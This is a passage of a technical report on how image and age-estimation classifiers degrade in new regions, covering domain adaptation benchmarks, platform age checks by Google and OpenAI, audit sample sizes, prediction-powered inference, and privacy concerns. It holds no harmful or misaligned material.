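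The same pattern appeared in networks the team pretrained in three ways, including some on race-balanced data, and even in a network with random weights. The pattern looks like the offset in the two-region example. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining anything. Their classifiers detect disease, and the tests could have missed small differences in ranking, since a typical gap had to reach about 0.08 in AUROC to be significant in the first hospital.

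### Tests on real geographic shift

Researchers developed many adaptation methods on artificial shifts, such as from photographs to sketches, and the methods often do well there. Kalluri and colleagues tested eight of them, including the domain-adversarial method, on their American and Asian pictures. Each method used labelled pictures from one region and unlabelled pictures from the other.

| Training, from the United States to Asia | Scenes | Objects |
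|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 29.6% | 32.9% |
| Best of the eight methods | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| Target labels | 49.6% | 60.4% |

Using unlabelled pictures, all eight methods were less accurate than training on the source labels alone, for both scenes and objects. They were also less accurate in the opposite direction, from Asia to the United States. The best method nearly matched source-only training on objects.

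Sagawa and colleagues tested alignment and pretraining on the same kinds of shift as self-training. Their WILDS benchmark covers satellite pictures, microscope slides and wildlife photographs. The methods had unlabelled pictures from the target regions for every task below except the wildlife one. The team tried domain-adversarial training and CORAL, which matches the averages and correlations of the features in the two regions.

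| Task | Labels only | Domain-adversarial | CORAL | SwAV pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8% | 34.6% | 34.1% | 36.3% |
| Household wealth in new countries, correlation | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Tumours on slides from a new hospital, accuracy | 82.0% | 68.4% | 77.9% | 91.4% |
| Animals at new camera sites, score out of 100 | 32.2 | 31.9 | 27.9 | 29.0 |

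Alignment never beat training on the labels alone. Pretraining clearly helped only on the tumour slides, where hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan tissue. This suits SwAV, which teaches a network to ignore changes in colour and cropping. On land use, pretraining gained 1.5 points, while true labels for the same pictures would have gained 24. It lowered the result on wealth, which is a number, like age. Sagawa and colleagues chose each method's settings with labelled data from other regions, so a developer without such data would probably do worse.

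Pretraining on larger general-purpose datasets raises accuracy everywhere but does not close the gap. Kalluri and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, on 400 million captioned pictures and on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, and trained each on American labels. The networks pretrained on larger datasets generally did better in Asia, but even the best remained well below what they achieved when trained on Asian labels.

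Goyal and colleagues (2022) also tested how well networks recognise household objects from 289 homes in 54 countries, after training each network on ImageNet labels for similar objects. *DINOv3* (2025) repeated the test with newer networks. An answer counts as correct if the object is among the network's five best guesses.

| Network | Africa | Europe | African error ÷ European error |
|---|---|---|---|
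| ImageNet, with labels | 54.2% | 76.2% | 1.9 |
| SEER, largest version | 65.9% | 85.6% | 2.4 |
| DINOv2 | 74.0% | 89.7% | 2.5 |
| DINOv3 | 76.7% | 90.7% | 2.5 |

The accuracy gap between African and European homes narrowed from 22 percentage points to 14, and African homes gained the most points. However, errors fell by a larger proportion in Europe, so the network went from about twice to two and a half times as likely to fail on an object in an African home as on one in a European home. Whether fairness increased depends on the measure, but recognition improved a great deal in both regions.

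A larger comparison casts doubt on Goyal and colleagues' preferences for uncurated pictures and for large networks. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 networks trained on pictures with text. The tasks were to recognise hair colour in celebrities, where blond men are rare, and types of car against misleading backgrounds. On the cars, networks trained on a filtered set of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% accuracy on their worst group, while those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size averaged 54.1%. Making a network larger without changing its training data lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 0.6 points on hair colour and 4.2 points on cars. More training data was associated with better worst-group results on both tasks. Neither task involves age or region, but a developer choosing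 a pretrained network for a new country has reason to look at how its training pictures were selected as well as how many there were.

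## Limits of a larger unlabelled user base

A company that wants data from a new region usually starts with its own users. A social network can have tens of millions of users in a country where it has verified nobody's age. Self-training, reweighting and pretraining can all use these users' pictures or activity without labels. But a platform's users differ from the population of their region, and no amount of unlabelled data from them is enough to measure how many minors an age check wrongly accepts.

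### How users differ from the population

A platform's users are not a random sample of a country's population, because people join only if they have a phone, a connection and a reason to. Suppose an age check wrongly accepts 4% of a country's urban minors and 12% of its rural ones, whose phones take worse pictures. If 60% of minors live in cities, the national false positive rate (FPR) is 7.2%. If 90% of the platform's minors live in cities, the FPR among them is 4.8%. Measuring the FPR on a million of the platform's minors would give 4.8% almost exactly, while a random sample of 500 minors from the whole country would give 7.2%, plus or minus 2.3 points. The 4.8% figure is right for a check on today's users, but not once the platform spreads to the countryside or the developer sells the check to other services.

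Age rules also change who is in the data. ABC News' *Malaysia enforces ban on social media accounts for children younger than 16* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Malaysia began barring children under 16 from having accounts on platforms with at least 8 million users in the country. Clara Koh, a policy director at Meta, had warned that the ban could push teenagers into unregulated parts of the internet. Two months later, The Star's *Malaysia was confident in its social media ban* (2026) reported that children were still on TikTok.

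The children who stay on a platform after such a rule takes effect are an unusual group, because they lied about their age or got past a check. In region A of the two-region example, a cut-off of 1.0 removes 84% of minors and raises the average score among minors from 0 to 1.53. The remaining minors no longer form a cluster separate from the adults, so self-training cannot help. Collecting data on more of these users would only measure the same unusual group more precisely.

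False birth dates are a problem even without a ban. Karal (2026) reports in *YouTube, Türkiye'de yaş tahmini dönemini başlattı* that Google's age model, introduced in Türkiye in September 2026, assesses users even if they entered an older birth date when they signed up. This sensible precaution implies that declared ages make poor labels. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are minors and 60 of those minors claim to be adults. Minors then make up 7% of the declared adults. Few adults claim to be children, so most of the errors label minors as adults, and a classifier trained on declared ages learns that some typical teenage behaviour is adult.

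The share of users who lie about their age probably differs between countries too, since a ban gives 14-year-olds a reason to lie that those elsewhere may not have. A developer could easily mistake this for a regional difference in behaviour. According to McConvey (2026), in *Google rolls out age inference in Canada*, an international standard on age checks, ISO/IEC 27566-1, says that age inference should rely on verified information, which raises questions about Google calling its system age estimation.

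### An identity-check company's records

Companies that inspect identity documents have more reliable records, but their customers are no more representative. *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition* (Bruveris, Gietema and colleagues, 2020) used 6.8 million pairs of pictures from Onfido, a British company that checks people's identities for other businesses. Each pair is a selfie and a photograph of the person's identity document.

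| Continent that issued the document | Share of pairs | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 61.0% | 29.0% | 16.5% |
| America | 15.1% | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| Asia | 4.7% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Africa | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Oceania | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Unknown | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The columns for men and women don't add up to the total because many records lack the person's sex. Among records that include it, Asian men outnumber Asian women by more than three to one, while the ratio in Europe is below two to one. The records cover people who had a document and used a service that bought Onfido's checks.

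Bruveris and colleagues studied face matching rather than demographic classification. They started with a network trained on celebrity pictures, which rejected more than 20% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in 100,000. Further training on pairs from Onfido's customers reduced the share of genuine pairs rejected to 0.6%, but the differences between continents grew. The false match rate for African pairs was then about 100 times the overall rate and 63 times the European rate.

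Bruveris and colleagues then changed how often the training procedure drew pairs from each continent. One version drew from all continents equally often, and another gave Africa and Asia three times the weight of the others. A third adjusted the weights during training, so that a continent with ten times the false match rate of another got four times its weight. All three narrowed the gaps, and the ratio between the African and European false match rates fell from 63 to 2.5, but the network also rejected slightly more genuine pairs.

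The gap between continents narrowed, but differences within them remained. After the third version of resampling, the false match rate within China was about six times the rate for Asia as a whole. Resampling by country with fixed weights further improved results for most countries. It also lowered the false match rates for both men and women, but the gap between them widened.

This result is encouraging for regions with a small share of the data, but it is little evidence about unlabelled data, because every pair was known to show the same person and the document supplied the country. Africa's 0.5% also amounts to about 34,000 pairs, whereas Panić's unsuccessful oversampling had only 231 Black faces to repeat in one dataset. The equivalent for an age check would be about 34,000 African faces with verified ages. Bruveris and colleagues add that camera quality and the holograms on documents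 may explain part of the gaps, so their experiment doesn't establish how much is due to the faces themselves.

### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose an age classifier labels 70% of the users in a new region as adults. That fits a region where 75% of users are adults and the FPR is 10%. It fits equally well if 50% are adults and the FPR is 50%. The true positive rate (TPR) is 90% in both cases. For 1,000 users, the numbers are:

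| | Adults accepted | Adults rejected | Minors accepted | Minors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% adults, FPR 10% | 675 | 75 | 25 | 225 |
| 50% adults, FPR 50% | 450 | 50 | 250 | 250 |

The classifier accepts 700 people and rejects 300 in both rows. The only difference is that 225 of the accepted adults and 25 of the rejected adults in the first case are minors in the second. Everyone has the same selfie, score and viewing history in both cases, so the unlabelled data is identical, and no method can tell the cases apart without a label or an assumption. With a million users, the check lets through 25,000 minors in the first case and 250,000 in the second.

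The unlabelled data supply only the 70%. If the TPR is 90%, each possible share of adults implies a different FPR:

| Share of users who are adults | FPR that gives 70% labelled adult |
|---|---|
| 77.8% | 0% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% |

A random sample of a million users is enough to estimate the 70% to within about 0.1 percentage points, and a hundred million users are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. The larger sample doesn't rule out any of the possible FPRs in the column.

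Developers can choose a row by making an assumption. The label-shift correction, for example, gives 75% adults because it assumes the FPR is still 10%. Self-training in the two-region example assumed that each cluster of scores was an age group. These assumptions may well be right in a particular region, but adding more unlabelled users doesn't test them.

A census can't reliably replace labels for estimating the share of adults on a platform, because it describes the whole population. In a country where half the people are adults, a platform that bars under-16s could easily have 75% adults among its users. Someone who combined the census figure with the 70% would then conclude that the FPR was 50% when it was 10%.

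### How few labels are enough

A random sample of twenty minors with verified ages would nearly always be enough to tell whether the FPR in the example is 10% or 50%. The classifier would accept about two of them at 10% and about ten at 50%. A developer who chose the lower rate whenever the classifier accepted five or fewer would be wrong about 1% of the time if the true rate were 10% and about 2% of the time if it were 50%.

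Measuring a rate precisely takes more. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n people is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the classifier wrongly accepts 5% of the verified minors, the margin depends on their number as follows:

| Verified minors | Margin around 5% |
|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 1,825 | 1.0 point |
| 7,300 | 0.5 points |

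The formula slightly understates the uncertainty for small samples. With 10 errors among 200 minors, a more careful calculation gives a range of about 2.7% to 9%. If none of the 200 pass, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

These numbers apply to each group separately, so an audit of 12 groups (two sexes in each of NIST's six regions) would need about 21,900 verified minors for a margin of one point in each group. Comparing regions also takes more people than a rough check of one region. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an FPR of 10% in one region and 5% in another, an auditor needs about 435 minors from each, which is a modest number for a company with millions of users.

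The verified minors have to be a random sample, but the verified ages that platforms already collect are not. Google and OpenAI ask for proof of age mainly when their model has classified someone as under 18 and the person objects. Successful appeals come from adults the model misclassified, so they provide information about the false negative rate. A 15-year-old whom the model takes for an adult has no reason to send in a passport, so even millions of appeals in a country might not reveal the false positive rate there.

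Some labels from appeals are also predictions. When users dispute their classification, OpenAI sends them to the identity firm Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. If a user provides only a selfie, the new label comes from a second demographic classifier.

Persona publishes its mean absolute error (MAE) by race. For men aged 18 to 24, the age group most likely to need an appeal, the MAE is 2.0 years for White faces and 2.9 for South Asian ones. Its "East Asian" group covers everyone of Asian descent from outside the Indian subcontinent, so readers can't tell how well it works on Indonesian faces. An Australian government trial had a sample of only 206 for the darkest skin types, with an MAE of 1.95 years, against 1.39 for the lightest types. In the same trial, the software estimated one 15-year-old Indigenous participant to be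 62, which raised the average error for all 15-year-olds to 2.5 years.

### Combining a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one

Unlabelled users are still useful next to a labelled sample. Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a classifier's predictions on everyone and corrects them with the errors it makes on a few labelled people:

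estimate = average prediction over all users + average of (truth − prediction) over the labelled users

Suppose a company wants to estimate the share of adults among a million users. Its classifier labels 70% of them as adults, and the company verifies the ages of 500 chosen at random. With adults counted as 1 and minors as 0, the correction is the average of the true value minus the classifier's label among the verified users. In the region with a 50% FPR, about 25% of the verified users are minors labelled as adults, who each contribute −1, and about 5% are adults labelled as minors, who each contribute +1. The correction is therefore −20 points, which gives the correct estimate of 50%. In the region with a 10% FPR, the correction is +5 points and the estimate is 75%.

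The estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is, as long as the labelled people are a random sample of the users. A bad classifier only makes it less precise. The uncertainty has two parts:

variance = variance of the predictions / N + variance of (truth − prediction) / n

Here N is the number of unlabelled users and n the number of labelled ones. A later refinement multiplies the predictions by a weight, which shrinks towards zero if they say little about the truth. With 500 labels and a million unlabelled users, the 95% margins are:

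| Method | 75% adults, FPR 10% | 50% adults, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 labels alone | 3.8 points | 4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.7 points | 4.5 points |
| The same, with the best weight | 2.5 points | 3.9 points |

Where the classifier works well, its predictions make 500 labels as useful as about 960, or about 1,170 with the best weight. Where it works badly, the basic method does slightly worse than ignoring the unlabelled users, and even the best weight gives only a small gain. Unlabelled users therefore help a company least in the regions where its classifier is worst.

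Adding more unlabelled users soon makes little difference. In the region with a 10% FPR, the margin of error is 2.9 points with 10,000 unlabelled users and 2.7 with a million. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 labels.

The precision of the FPR estimate depends mostly on the labels. A random sample of 500 labelled users from a region with 75% adults contains only about 125 minors, so an estimated FPR of 10% would have a margin of error of more than five percentage points. As with Schmutz and colleagues' correction, the guarantee doesn't cover labels from a different country.

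### Estimating accuracy without any labels

Several methods are meant to estimate a classifier's accuracy in a new region from unlabelled data alone. Each replaces the missing labels with an assumption, and the two-region example shows what happens when that assumption is wrong.

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the classifier's confidence. If a well-calibrated classifier is 90% confident about each of 100 people, about 90 of its answers are right. Suppose that in region A the classifier turns each score into the correct probability of being an adult. Its average confidence there is 84.1%, which equals its accuracy. In region B, where everyone scores 0.5 higher, its average confidence is 84.5%, so it appears slightly more accurate than in A, but its true accuracy is 81.2%. The same probabilities imply a false positive rate of about 21% in B, but the true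 rate is 30.9%.

A refinement called average thresholded confidence adjusts for overconfident classifiers. The developer finds the confidence level at which the share of labelled source examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the source data. If that accuracy is 84%, then 84% of source examples exceed the level. The share of target examples above the same level is the estimate of target accuracy. In the example, the estimate is 84.3%, which is no better, because the offset moves people past the cut-off without lowering the classifier's confidence in its predictions about them.

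Other methods compare two separately trained networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. On many image benchmarks, pairs of networks that agree less in a new setting are less accurate there. But two networks trained on the same source region are likely to have the same offset. Two classifiers with cut-offs of 1.0 and 1.02 would disagree about only 0.5% of people in region B, though each misclassifies nearly 19% of them.

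These methods work best when the new pictures look unlike the training pictures, for example because they are blurred. A drop in confidence after a launch in a new country is a good reason to collect labels. Steady confidence is weak evidence that the classifier works there, because people in that country can look older or younger at a given age than those in the training data without the classifier's confidence changing.

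### What platforms have disclosed about new countries

Google has used its age model in more countries than it has published results for. It has used the model in Europe since 2020, according to *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe* (Kroeber-Riel, 2025). When Google began testing it on a small group of American users in July 2025, Brooks, a Google vice-president, wrote in *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (2025) that it had already "worked well" in select markets, but did not name the markets or define "worked well". Google then extended the model to Australia, according to its *Ensuring a safer online experience*. It also planned to screen Google Play users in Singapore by March 2026 because the regulator required it (The Star, *Google to screen, block Singapore users under 18 years old*, 2025).

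By June 2026, YouTube listed Australia, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Economic Area as places where the model runs. Canada and Türkiye followed in September and Malaysia in October. The announcements describe the signals the model uses and the restrictions it triggers, but give no error rate for any country. Blake (2026), in *Google Starts Using AI in Canada to Flag Under-18 Accounts*, writes that the practical test of the Canadian launch is how many adults the model wrongly flags.

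The signals give some reason to expect regional differences. Google's model uses searches, viewing history and the age of the account. In a country where many adults went online recently, a new account is weaker evidence of its owner's age than it is in Britain. Exam revision, football and religious videos may also attract different age groups in Malaysia and the United States. Google may have retrained or recalibrated the model for each country, but it hasn't said so in its announcements.

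OpenAI started using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026 but delayed it by a few weeks in the EU to meet regional requirements. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and the stated age. The times when students are active depend on local school hours, and some countries run schools in morning and afternoon shifts. OpenAI says that using the model helps the company learn which signals improve accuracy. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people talk about as a signal and says the prediction isn't perfect, but gives no accuracy figures.

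The only public error rate came from the press. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder puts the number of ChatGPT users under 18 at about 100 million a week, so at that error rate about 12 million minors would be classified as adults. Some adults have complained of the opposite error, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes some who were placed in the teenage version.

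Like other overall rates, 12% could combine a rate of 7% in countries with 80% of the minors and 32% elsewhere.

Kroeber-Riel says that in Europe Google keeps basic protections on until it is confident that a user is an adult. OpenAI applies its teenage settings when it is unsure of a user's age. These cautious defaults help if the model is less confident in an unfamiliar region, but they also restrict more adults. They don't protect minors whom the model confidently classifies as adults, as in region B.

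Less is public about Meta. Blake reports that it has tested AI detection of underage users in Canada, but gives no results.

### Consent, data protection and the case for collecting more

Google stresses that its age model collects no new personal data, but using someone's search history to guess their age is still a new use of that data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for each purpose for which a company uses personal data, and it restricts reuse for purposes incompatible with the original one. Where a company relies on consent, which is one of several possible bases, children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16 need a parent's permission. Data from children, which an age classifier needs most, is therefore among the hardest to obtain.

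Companies set different limits on how they use people's data. Persona says it trained its age model on more than a million images from consenting people and never trains on pictures its customers submit. OpenAI lets users object to its use of their data for age prediction, and it exempts adults who verify their age from further predictions. Bruveris and colleagues could have used a classifier to guess the missing sexes in Onfido's records, but they chose not to, in order to limit their processing of sensitive data. As a result, they knew less about the gap between men and women.

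Regulators worry about the checks as well as the training. In *Age Assurance*, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepts that some measures are needed to protect children online, but is concerned that people may have to reveal sensitive information to access a service. In Malaysia, officials told platforms to check government documents, and the companies resisted, apparently because of privacy concerns. Benjamin Loh, a social scientist at Monash University in Malaysia, told the Associated Press that platforms could end up storing sensitive data without adequate safeguards. Kroeber-Riel argues that universal checks would exclude people who have no identity document, though Google has a commercial interest in that argument.

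People who favour wider collection argue first from child protection. If nobody gathers verified faces or accounts in Bangladesh, Bangladeshi minors get a worse check than British ones, and more Bangladeshi adults may have to hand over documents because the classifier misjudges them. Privacy rules that keep people out of the training data then reduce those same people's privacy. OpenAI takes a similar position on teenagers in general, promising to "prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*.

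This is a good argument for collecting labelled examples, but a much weaker one for using everyone's data. An audit needs a few hundred to a few thousand verified minors per group, whom a company could recruit and pay with their parents' consent. Training a classifier for a new region may take tens of thousands of labelled people, which is more intrusive but still involves only a tiny fraction of a national user base. Scanning the pictures or histories of 50 million users affects far more people and leaves the false positive rate as uncertain as before. Unlabelled data can still improve a classifier's general features, but a company needs labels to find out whether it did.

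Asking for consent brings the selection problem back on a smaller scale. In the Senegalese study of age estimation, 31% of the women selected did not take part. Suppose an audit of minors had the same participation and found an FPR of 5% among those who agreed. The rate for the whole group would be 3.4% if none of the minors who declined would have passed, and 35% if all of them would have. The true rate is probably much nearer the lower figure, but an auditor can only narrow the range by persuading some of those who declined to change their minds.
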